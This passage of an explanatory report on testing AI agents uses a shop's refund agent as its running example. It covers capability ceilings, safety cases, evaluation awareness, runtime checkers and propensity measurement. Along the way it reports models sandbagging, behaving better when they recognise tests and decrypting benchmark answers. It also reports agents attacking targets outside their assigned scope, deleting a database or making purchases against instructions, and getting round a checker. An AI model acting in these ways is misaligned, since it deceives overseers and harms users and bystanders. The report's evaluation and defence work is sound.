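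A task counted as solved if any submission was right. That rule suits a ceiling on ability, because an attacker needs only one attempt to succeed. It would overstate the refund agent's performance against a minimum requirement, because the customer gets the agent's final decision and nobody has told the agent which of its drafts was correct.

The second study, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), varied the scaffold. It ran five models on GAIA, the test of web browsing and file handling that Rabanser and colleagues also used. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. When Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions was 28 points. With those runs counted as failures,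 it was 14. For GPT-5.5 it was 6.

Barnett and Thiergart suggested, very tentatively, that abilities might become easier to bring out as developers trained models to work as agents. Starace registered a similar prediction in advance, that the most capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results didn't support it. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large token limits, so a test with a small fixed limit may understate their abilities more than those of older models. Starace's study is the weaker of the two because it had a single author, switched off the models' reasoning modes, and gave the simple loop different tools from the other scaffolds, which may account for some of the 28 points.

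### Models that underperform on purpose

In the cases described so far, the test missed an ability because the evaluators didn't find the right method to bring it out. A model might also deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a test for hacking ability and does badly on it so that its developers adopt security measures that are too weak.

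Sandbagging undermines a ceiling because a model that won't do a task may produce the same record as one that can't. When a model sandbags, r in the earlier equation falls towards zero, so a thousand more failed attempts barely change the estimate. The capability formula covers only runs in which the system attempts the task, so strictly the evaluator should exclude sandbagged runs, but a skilful imitation of an honest failure looks like an attempt. Sandbagging is less of a problem for a floor, because a model can't fake an ability by holding back. If it underperforms, the shop misses out on a useful product.

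One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on correct solutions, so that it learns to perform as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known kinds of software vulnerability, where people can supply the solutions. It does not work for abilities no human has, because nobody can write the solutions.

### The argument from inability

Developers need ceilings because the simplest argument that a system is safe is that it isn't capable of doing serious harm. In a safety case (an assurance case about safety), this is an *inability argument*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives as a sample the claim that a system cannot do serious harm, however people alter or use it. The argument needs several premises:

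1. Anyone or anything causing the harm through the system would need it to have a certain ability at a certain level.
2. Tests found the system below that level.
3. The testers elicited the ability at least as well as any user, or the system itself, ever will.
4. Nothing after the tests, such as new tools or training, will raise the ability to that level.

This argument is attractive because nobody has to predict what the system will choose to do. If the premises are true, even a malicious system with malicious users can't cause the harm. The same paper also offers training a model to refuse harmful requests as support for the claim, which seems a mistake because a model that refuses may still be able to comply, as jailbreaks show.

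Developers can no longer use this argument once the system reaches the level in the first premise, however well it behaves. In practice they have to abandon it earlier, when testers can no longer defend the third premise. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will stop working for sufficiently advanced systems, and that eventually so will *control arguments*, which are arguments that safeguards would stop a system even if it tried to cause harm. Developers would then have to argue that the system could do harm but reliably won't, which is a claim about behaviour.

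*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case that extends an earlier one from Google DeepMind. The earlier case relied on models being unable to evade oversight. The extended case keeps that argument but relies mainly on controls. The review lists objections to the inability argument that remain open. A model may use strategies that no human would, so comparing it with human ability may understate the risk. It may also evade its overseers without being as stealthy as a person, and the tests of stealth were deliberately less realistic than actual use. Many of these objections would defeat an inability argument on its own, but they matter less here because of the controls. According to the review, there is "a strong case" for dropping the inability argument altogether.

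### OpenAI's decision about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI faced losing the argument that a model lacked a dangerous ability. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

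On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. The evidence consisted of preliminary evaluations and expert opinions. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra Critical, the first model to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with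 experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

The September decision therefore rested on successes, the kind of evidence that tests supply best. In August, by contrast, OpenAI acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. If Barnett and Thiergart are right, "cannot rule out", taken literally, would apply to almost any model, yet OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower "High" level. In practice, the phrase must mean that Astra's results were too close to the threshold, but OpenAI gave no figure in its August statement for how close is too close.

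After designating Astra, OpenAI based its case for release on refusals, monitoring and restricted access. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in twelve still got through, which would be alarming if refusals were the only protection, so OpenAI adds separate systems to detect misuse and stop unauthorised actions.

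### Margins, experts and repeated tests

Defenders of ceilings can reply that no engineer proves a bridge will never fall. Evaluators could set the limit well below the dangerous level, ask experts whether that margin is credible, and test again whenever something changes. Barnett and Thiergart themselves recommend conservative red lines, at which developers would stop until they had a better argument for safety.

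The logistic curve used for floors shows how large a margin this takes. Suppose the shop wants the agent's chance of exploiting a payment flaw at demand level d to be at most q = 0.001 per attempt. Its ability must then satisfy

$$\theta \le d - \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{1-q}{q} - m$$

where m is the extra ability that better elicitation might reveal. The logarithm is about 6.9. To estimate m, treat all the tasks in a benchmark as equally demanding. The jump from 5% to 71% under Project Naptime is then a shift of 3.8/a. Starace cites a smaller one, from 33% to 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software engineering benchmark, which is 1.2/a. Allowing for a jump the size of Naptime's, an agent with a = 1 must test nearly 11 levels below the flaw, further than Zhou and colleagues' whole scale from 0 to 5+. With a = 3, about 3.6 levels would do.

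A safety margin can therefore support a claim about the limit of a system's ability if its success rate falls steeply as tasks get harder and the dangerous task is far beyond what it can do. For example, it is reasonable to conclude that a small model which can barely follow a refund policy won't hack into a bank. The argument is weak for a model near the threshold, and evaluators have hardly any data on success rates as low as 0.001. The next elicitation method could also improve performance more than Naptime did.

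Experts can learn things from reading failed runs that the scores don't show. An agent that finds the flaw in the payment software but makes a typing error in the attack is much closer to success than one that never opens the right file. Astra's case suggests that experts are good at recognising danger when a model displays it. Their opinion that a model is safe deserves less weight, because they may not have thought of the method that would work, and a model's strengths can differ greatly from a person's.

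UK AISI lists new tools, fine-tuning and newly discovered elicitation methods among the reasons to test a model again after its release. But retesting helps only if the new test differs from the old one. If three teams work independently and each has a 50% chance of finding an ability, there is a one in eight chance that all three will miss it. If they all use the same scaffold, that chance could be close to one in two.

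Developers also test successive models for weaker forms of a dangerous ability, hoping for early warning. The warning comes too late if the next model improves more than they expected, or if the weaker and dangerous forms first appear in the same model.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which over 100 researchers and officials discussed at a conference that April, makes the strongest general statement on the question. It states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". It mentions a model that gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, a flaw testers discovered only after the model's release. It also expresses hope that better measurement will reduce the need for large safety margins. The studies from 2026 have begun to provide that measurement, but they have mostly shown that the margins need to be large.

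A defensible ceiling for the refund agent would say that customers who can only send messages and photographs, and who have no access to the model's weights, cannot get the agent to exploit the payment software with two weeks of skilled effort. The shop can test that claim, and should test it again when the supplier changes the model or somebody publishes a new method of attack. The claim doesn't cover attackers who spend six months trying, or an agent that hid its ability from the specialists, so the shop still needs its limits on what the agent can access.

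## Whether good behaviour in tests assures good behaviour in use

In the shop's tests, the refund agent handled 3,000 replayed autumn requests and never paid against a missing order. By the 3/n rule, its violation rate is at most 0.1%, but only for runs like those in the test. It may behave worse in use because customers send different requests, because somebody changes the model or its tools, or because the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

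We can't always tell from a real failure which of the three reasons applied. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Internal assessments had rated both agents capable. The shop needs to tell the reasons apart because each has a different remedy.

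### Requests that the test did not contain

Machine-learning researchers call a difference between test inputs and real ones *distribution shift*. Suppose gift returns make up 2% of requests in autumn and 40% in the week after Christmas, and that the agent makes a forbidden payment on 1% of gift returns and never on anything else. Its violation rate is then 0.02% in autumn, within the shop's limit of 0.1%, but 0.4% after Christmas. The autumn test would include about 60 gift returns, and the agent would have a 55% chance of handling all of them without a violation.

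If the shop knows how the mix of requests will change, it can calculate how bad the effect could be. Let $w_k$ be the share of requests of kind k in the test, $w'_k$ their share in use, and $v_k$ the agent's violation rate on them. Then

$$v_{\text{use}} = \sum_k w'_k v_k \;\le\; c \sum_k w_k v_k = c\, v_{\text{test}}, \qquad c = \max_k \frac{w'_k}{w_k}$$

Gift returns become 20 times as common, and no other kind of request grows as much, so c is 20. Multiplying the autumn limit of 0.1% by 20 gives a limit of 2% for that week, or up to 40 bad payments in 2,000 requests. Testing 3,000 gift returns separately would give a much tighter limit.

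This calculation fails for any kind of request that was missing from the test, because c is then infinite. If customers start sending AI-generated photographs of broken goods, the autumn results give no upper limit on how often the agent will pay those customers.

### Changes to the model or its tools

An agent can also fail on familiar requests after a change to its software. Suppose the order database starts giving dates with the month first. It records a delivery on 3 April as 04/03, which the agent reads as 4 March. On 20 April the agent refuses a valid return because it counts 47 days since delivery instead of 17.

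Rabanser and colleagues test for this by reordering data fields, changing date formats and renaming parts of the tools. They then compare the agent's accuracy before and after:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{accuracy before}},\, 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy drops from 96% to 84% scores 0.875 (84 divided by 96). The shop should look at the two accuracies as well as the ratio, because an agent that gets half its cases right both times scores a perfect 1.

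The shop can ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model, so it knows when to repeat its tests. This works less well for an agent that keeps notes on past conversations, since its behaviour can change without any update to the model.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on that recognition. Test results become misleading only if the model acts on the recognition, but this is the hardest of the three to measure.

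A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, provides some of the best evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims of their own, and measured how often the models took covert actions. They also added passages about being tested to the models' written reasoning, or removed them. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), reasoning about a test made covert actions less frequent. Some of the training's apparent benefit may therefore have come from models noticing that they were being tested.

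The same study found that models mentioned tests more often as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) went on. The increase was large even in training aimed only at improving capabilities, so developers may produce evaluation awareness unintentionally. Anthropic reported a similar trend for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training.

Newer measurements suggest that what a model says unprompted does not reliably show what it has noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only their reasoning would have concluded that the newer model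 recognised tests less often.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They chose the questions separately for each model because wording that worked well with one could fail with another. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

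Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice without being asked, provided the models answer honestly. A model that underperformed on purpose would escape detection. Their examples of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. The ratings also depended partly on which model had written the transcript, regardless of which model judged it. The results are good evidence that current models can often recognise tests, but Li and colleagues didn't measure whether recognising a test changes how the models behave.

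Heidari and colleagues looked inside six openly available models for signs that they recognise tests. They used 16 pairs of prompts to find a pattern in each model's internal activity that separates talking to an evaluator from talking to a real user. In every model, the pattern at the best layer distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But it was hardly better than a random pattern at predicting which answers would mention a test.

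They also concluded that the models rarely mention tests, but this result depends heavily on the scoring. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 3 and gave at least 93.9% of them a zero. When Heidari and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 instead, the judge scored more than half the answers from the fully trained Olmo models above zero, compared with about 3–6% on the 0-to-3 scale.

Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, cited by Heidari and colleagues, found that stated awareness of being tested had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved in benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests in a safety test. Deckenbach and colleagues found that training models on documents about how evaluations work improved their scores on safety tests, although the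 models never mentioned being tested.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In two of 1,266 problems on a web-search benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The effect of recognising a test evidently varies between models and tests, so the shop can't apply a standard correction.

It can still work out what is at stake. Let a be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, $v_r$ its violation rate in those runs, and $v_u$ its rate in the others:

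$$v_{\text{test}} = a\,v_r + (1-a)\,v_u$$

In the worst case, the agent never breaks a rule when it recognises a test and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 90% of tests (a = 0.9), only about 300 of the 3,000 clean runs are informative, and the upper limit on the violation rate in use rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the runs provide no evidence about its conduct in use.

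The most direct remedy is to remove the difference between tests and use. The shop could send live requests to the agent while staff make the actual decisions, then compare the agent's decisions with theirs. Until its first reply, the agent would see what it would see in use. After that, the conversation would differ because the customer would be answering staff. For its simulated tests, the shop could use Li and colleagues' method to check whether the agent can distinguish them from real conversations. If it can, the simulated customers may be too polite, or their order numbers too tidy.

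### Agents that left their assigned scope

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge that showed how a behaviour requirement can hold in most runs and still fail in some. Scientific American reports that seven models made 122 attempts, and in 10 of them the agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. From the figures that UK AISI gives for each model, the rates were:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Rate |
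|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The actions targeted real people and organisations on the internet, although UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Its staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The test conditions limit what can be concluded from these rates. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. UK AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off filters that normally block misuse. Nobody told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which UK AISI considers a possible cause. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* adds that the two models aren't commercially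 available in the configurations tested, and that UK AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident.

So a refund agent won't necessarily leave its scope in 21% of runs. But the incident shows why giving an agent a rule protects less than limiting its permissions. The agents didn't break out of their isolated environment. UK AISI had given them internet access, and the intended boundary was partly an instruction and partly an unstated assumption.

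UK AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without access to the real internet. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that other models simulated the results of every tool call, and that the test used challenges on which earlier attempts had failed. Astra still attacked simulated open-source projects outside its assignment. This design is safer for bystanders, but its results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a simulation may break rules because it expects no consequences. It could therefore break rules more often in a simulation than in real use.

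### Why no general procedure can verify every agent

A mathematical proof would avoid these problems, because it would cover every possible run. Jilk (2016) argues in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that no general procedure can provide such proofs for all agents.

He describes an agent as a program P that takes the history so far and chooses the next action. A behavioural standard is a set G of acceptable histories. He assumes that the empty history is acceptable, that some histories are not, and that from every acceptable history the agent has at least one action that keeps it acceptable. An agent meets the standard if

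$$h \in G \;\Rightarrow\; h \cdot P(h) \cdot x \in G \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ and every next observation } x$$

where the dots mean "followed by". Some programs meet this condition and others do not. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science from 1953, states that no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has such a property. Hence no procedure can decide for every agent whether it meets the standard.

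The reason is clearer with a refund agent built around an arbitrary computer program, Q. After deciding its first request correctly, the agent runs Q for one step. After deciding its second correctly, it runs Q for two steps, and so on. If Q ever finishes, the agent pays the next customer without checking the order. The agent therefore always obeys the look-up rule if and only if Q never finishes. A procedure that could determine whether any given agent always obeys the rule could also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

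Jilk calls the result unsurprising, and it has two important limits. First, it depends on histories of unlimited length. If the shop considered only one message of up to 1,000 characters, a computer could in principle try every possible message, although an alphabet of 100 symbols allows about $10^{2000}$ of them. Second, and more usefully, the theorem concerns a single procedure for all agents, and the shop has only one agent. Jilk notes that developers can still prove things about particular agents, most easily about one that never acts.

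Such proofs take a lot of work. Jilk points out that developers would need a new one after every change to the code, and that a proof about an agent that learns must cover everything it might learn. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will follow a refund policy, so the practical question is which simpler systems developers can prove will behave as required.

### What model checking proves

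*Model checking* works for agents whose decisions follow explicit rules. Software explores every possible run of a model of the agent (here, a precise description of a program) and checks whether a logical property holds in all of them. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe how they use model checking for agents programmed with beliefs, goals and intentions.

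In one of their projects, a robot tried to keep a person away from danger. A planner suggested two or three tasks, a simulator predicted their outcomes, and a rule-based program chose between them using Asimov's three laws of robotics. For each law, one task in a pair could be better than the other, worse or equally good, so three tasks allow up to 27 combinations. The model checker searched the combinations for all three laws. It confirmed that whenever the program chose a task that endangered the robot, which the third law forbids, every alternative broke the first or second law.

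This proof is about the choice between tasks. It assumes that the tasks are labelled correctly, but the simulator could wrongly predict that the person will stop walking. Dennis and Fisher also say that they did not check whether these laws matched what people wanted.

Another project shows how a program can work correctly but have the wrong rules. Dennis and Fisher designed a smart home using the *principle of double effect*, an ethical theory that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Having the lights on counted as slightly bad (−1), because it uses electricity, and people being safe counted as good (+10). In a fire at night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. Although the total was strongly positive, the program applied the theory correctly and did not evacuate them, because the lights were a bad means to a good end.

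Dennis and Fisher conclude that developers should check specific scenarios as well as the general theory. In their scenario for the smart home, it should always evacuate people in a fire, day or night. They had not foreseen the fault themselves, and they think many people asked to approve the rules might have missed it too.

The refund shop could make part of its agent suitable for model checking by having the language model extract facts from the request and a small program apply the policy to them. With seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the order exists, whether the item is faulty and whether the claim exceeds £200, there are only 128 combinations. A model checker could cover them all and prove that the program never approves a payment without an order.

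Jilk objects that such layered designs verify an agent's intentions but not the hard part, interpreting the world and acting on it. If the language model mistakes a scratch for a fault, the small program will apply its rules correctly and still approve a payment that should have been refused. The objection is right about the whole agent, but the proof is still useful because it removes one source of error. Jilk accepts that such methods can help in narrow, regulated settings, and refund policy is much narrower than the general intelligence he was writing about.

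### Checking each action before it happens

Developers can avoid proving anything about the language model by putting a checker between it and its tools. The agent proposes an action, and the checker lets it through only if the resulting history would still satisfy the rule. Jilk calls this checker a "deontological governor". It judges one action at a time, so it doesn't have to predict everything the agent might do.

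The guarantee follows by induction. The history is acceptable at the start, and the checker allows only actions that keep it acceptable, so no sequence of actions can break the rule. This holds even for the agent that secretly runs Q. However, a program must be able to decide whether an action would break the rule before the action happens, which excludes rules like "Never pay a customer who later turns out to be lying". The agent must also have something harmless to do when the checker blocks an action. The shop's agent can always refer the case to staff.

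In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested a checker of this kind in simulated military planning. Its rules cover where aircraft and records may go, the order and timing of actions, and the meaning of text. It first tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world, and carries it out only if the result passes all the rules.

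Kekatos and colleagues' main experiment had 400 episodes in which a planner had to evacuate an urgent casualty and deliver the medical record. The planner was a fixed program designed to minimise travel time, with no information about the rules on sharing records. They varied whether the hospital that was quickest to reach was allowed to receive the record, whether any permitted hospital was reachable, and whether the planner already had authority to share the record.

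| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0.0% (95% interval up to 1.0%) |
| Episodes with the record delivered | 100% | 85.0% |

The checker blocked at least one action in 308 episodes. In 248 of these, the planner found a permitted way to deliver the record, usually with a couple of extra tool calls. It abandoned the other 60 because it could not reach any permitted hospital. Obeying the rules therefore caused the fall in deliveries.

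Kekatos and colleagues also tried a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the planner. When they planted a malicious instruction, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the checker and in none of 12 with it. Twelve episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%. The checker also blocked an average of 4.6 calls per episode when there was no malicious instruction, so it can interfere with harmless work.

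Taking earlier calls into account made a large difference. In a separate set of nine attacks, a simpler checker that judged each call in isolation missed two-thirds of the attacks and blocked a third of the harmless runs. The full checker stopped all nine and blocked no harmless runs, but only on a strict setting that also refuses suspected violations. Kekatos and colleagues designed the attacks around their own rules, and they acknowledge that this makes the result look better.

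Agents could get around the checker in two ways. Three tools could place a record somewhere without being checked against the rule on locations, and one agent found such a route by accident. An agent could also grant itself the authority that another rule required. Kekatos and colleagues fixed both problems but don't claim to have found every way around the checker. The refund shop could have the same problems if its checker covers payments but not gift vouchers, or if the agent can mark its own refund as approved by staff.

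### Which behaviour requirements the shop can guarantee

A checker can guarantee a behaviour requirement only if the events it concerns are ones that the checker can observe accurately and block in time. Most of the shop's requirements are only partly like this:

| Requirement | What software can enforce | What the shop can only estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Never pays without a qualifying order | Blocks payments for orders that don't exist, are over a year old or already have a refund | Whether the goods are really faulty |
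| Pays at most £200 per order without staff approval | Blocks any payment that would take the total above £200 | Whether staff examine the requests they approve |
| Refers every request above £200 | Refers them by amount before the agent sees them | Whether the order record shows the right amount |
| Never announces an unconfirmed payment | Holds back the standard confirmation message until the payment succeeds | Whether the agent claims in its own words to have paid |
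| Handles at least 95% of requests correctly | Nothing | The whole requirement |

The guarantees in the middle column still hold in the week after Christmas, after a change of model, and when the agent believes nobody is testing it. They hold only if the records are accurate, the checker is correct and the agent has no way around it. The shop should therefore list every tool that can move money or goods, try a forbidden action through each, and repeat this whenever it adds a tool.

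Any of the three reasons for behaviour to change could still make the estimates in the last column wrong. A checker that reads text doesn't solve this problem, because it can make mistakes too. Kekatos and colleagues, for example, used a fixed list of words, which an attacker could get around by paraphrasing. The shop therefore has to keep sampling live decisions for as long as it uses the agent.

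A checker also can't make the agent competent. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the checker may be able to hold back the refusal, but it can't supply a better decision. It can only pass the case to staff.

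## Whether ability and behaviour can be measured apart

Suppose the refund agent refuses a return as too late, and the customer replies with a photograph of a courier's receipt showing that the parcel arrived a week after the date in the shop's records. The agent refuses again. It may have been unable to read the receipt, or it may have read it correctly and refused anyway because it tends not to reverse its decisions. The log contains the same refusal either way. Training the agent to reconsider would help only in the second case.

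More tests of the same sort won't settle the question. Let w be the share of runs in which the agent genuinely attempts the task, and c its success rate in those runs. If it never succeeds without trying, its overall success rate is

$$s = wc$$

One agent with s = 0.6 might attempt every claim and get 60% of them right, while another might attempt 60% of them and get all of those right. Extra runs give the shop a more precise value of s but don't show which kind of agent it has. The first agent misses a capability floor of 0.95, while the second meets the floor but fails a duty to decide ordinary cases.

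The same doubt applies to capability ceilings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi worries that it may have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, though this is only a suspicion.

Even the term "capability evaluation" can cover both ability and behaviour. Carro and colleagues define capability evaluations as tests of what a system can and cannot do, and give deception as an example of a capability. A model that lies in such a test has shown that it can deceive, and perhaps that it tends to. If it never lies, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the inclination.

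To separate w from c, an evaluator needs a test in which one of them is already known. One such test uses tasks so easy that c is close to 1.

### Propensities that can be too weak or too strong

On the logistic curve that the shop used for its floors, more ability never lowers the chance of success, but more of a propensity such as firmness can. If a customer proves that the agent misread a date and also demands an extra £20 for the inconvenience, which the policy doesn't allow, an agent with too little firmness pays the £20 as well as what the customer is owed, and one with too much pays neither.

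In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues represent this with an interval. Each task has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and the agent is likely to succeed only if its propensity, θ, lies between them:

$$P = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\;\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{b_u - b_l}{2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

Here σ is the logistic function, r is half the width of the interval, and a sets how sharply success falls near the limits. The first factor in the numerator is small when the propensity is too weak, and the second is small when the propensity is too strong.

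The divisor and the adjusted slope a′ correct a fault in the plain product of the two factors. With a = 1, the plain product peaks at 0.91 for an interval from −2 to 4 but at only 0.39 for an interval from 0 to 1, so an agent with exactly the right propensity would appear likely to fail any task with a narrow interval. Dividing by $\sigma(a'r)^2$ raises the peak to 1 for every interval. The steeper slope for narrow intervals keeps the chance of success near 0.5 at both limits (between 0.50 and 0.57 when a = 1), so a limit can be read much like a demand level for ability.

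Suppose the interval for the request about the date and the £20 runs from −2 to 4, and a = 1. Then r is 3, a′ is about 1.396 and the divisor is about 0.970.

| Firmness θ | Lower factor | Upper factor | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.058 | over 0.999 | 0.06 |
| −2 | 0.500 | over 0.999 | 0.52 |
| −1.5 | 0.668 | over 0.999 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 4 | over 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.52 |
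| 6 | over 0.999 | 0.058 | 0.06 |

The agents at −4 and 6 fail equally often for opposite reasons, so a tester with only this request couldn't tell which way to retrain them. Likewise, a success rate of 0.69 fits an agent at −1.5 or at 3.5. A request with an interval from −3 to 0 would distinguish those two, because the first agent would almost always succeed and the second almost never would. Evaluators therefore use many tasks with different intervals and choose the θ that makes the observed successes and failures most probable.

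The ordinary ability curve is a special case of this formula. If $b_u$ rises without limit, so does r. Then $e^{1/r}$ approaches 1, a′ approaches a, and both the upper factor and the divisor approach 1. What remains is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))$$

which is the ability curve with $b_l$ as the demand level. In this model, an ability is a trait that a system can't have too much of.

A single midpoint can't replace the two limits, because intervals of very different widths can have the same midpoint. On some requests, such as a polite and valid claim, firmness makes no difference, so the interval is infinitely wide. On others the agent has to be almost exactly even-handed, so the interval is very narrow. Both intervals have their midpoint at zero.

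### Steering twelve models

To measure propensities this way, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues needed questions that a model would get wrong only because of its inclinations. They used generative AI to produce 1,412 easy multiple-choice questions about four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about.

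In one question, a researcher can choose guaranteed funding of $500, guaranteed funding of $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so $500 is the best choice, and only someone who likes risk for its own sake would gamble. The $400 option appeals to neither cautious nor reckless agents and is included to lower the score of a model that guesses. GPT-4.1 gave this question an interval from −1 to 3 on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. It started at 0 and moved outwards one level at a time, checking whether an agent at each level would still pick the best option more than half the time.

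The researchers tested ten open models from six families, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each model answered under seven different instructions, which ranged from an extreme bias in one direction (−3) to an extreme bias in the other (+3), and once with no instruction. The table gives the measured value of θ in four cases:

| Model and propensity | Told −3 | Told 0 | Told +3 | No instruction |
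|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, red over blue | −2.83 | 0.24 | 2.85 | −0.76 |
| Qwen 3-4B-Instruct, red over blue | −1.25 | 0.18 | 1.21 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.2, ultracrepidarianism | −1.64 | −0.61 | −0.18 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3.2, risk aversion | −0.27 | 1.33 | 3.30 | −2.79 |

Most models moved in the direction they were told to. The correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was the exception, with only 4 of the 12 models reaching 0.9. The same instruction moved some models much further than others, as the first two rows show.

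The Llama 3.2 results are harder to explain. When told to be as overconfident as possible, the model was still slightly cautious. The researchers suggest that it either couldn't follow the instruction or resisted it, but their method, which was designed to separate inability from disinclination, can't show which. The risk aversion results are odder still, because the model measured as far more reckless with no instruction than when told to take every risk. One possible explanation is that the questions weren't easy for a model with only 3 billion parameters, in which case some of its wrong answers reflect poor arithmetic.

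### Does knowing the propensity help?

A useful measure of propensity should improve predictions on other tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half could be answered from the passage, and for the other half the correct response was to say that the passage didn't contain the answer. They steered the models towards diffidence (−2), neutrality or overconfidence (+2), and trained a statistical model to predict which questions the steered models would get right.

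The predictor had an average AUROC of 0.667 over the 27 combinations of model and instruction that the paper lists when it used only the 18 demand ratings developed by Zhou and colleagues. Adding ratings for ultracrepidarianism raised the average to 0.683. Predictions improved in 18 of the 27 combinations and got worse in eight.

They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, none of them designed to test a propensity. When the benchmark was new to the predictor, propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019, with improvements for 10 of 12 models. When the predictor had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, small enough to be due to chance. On the 360 questions, replacing the intervals with their midpoints lowered AUROC by 0.009 to 0.017.

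These gains are real but small, and they support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract, that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on others. As the paper describes the predictor, its inputs were ratings of the questions and did not include the θ measured for each model. The comparison therefore shows that knowing which propensities a question calls for improves prediction, but it doesn't directly test whether a model's measured propensity carries over to new tasks.

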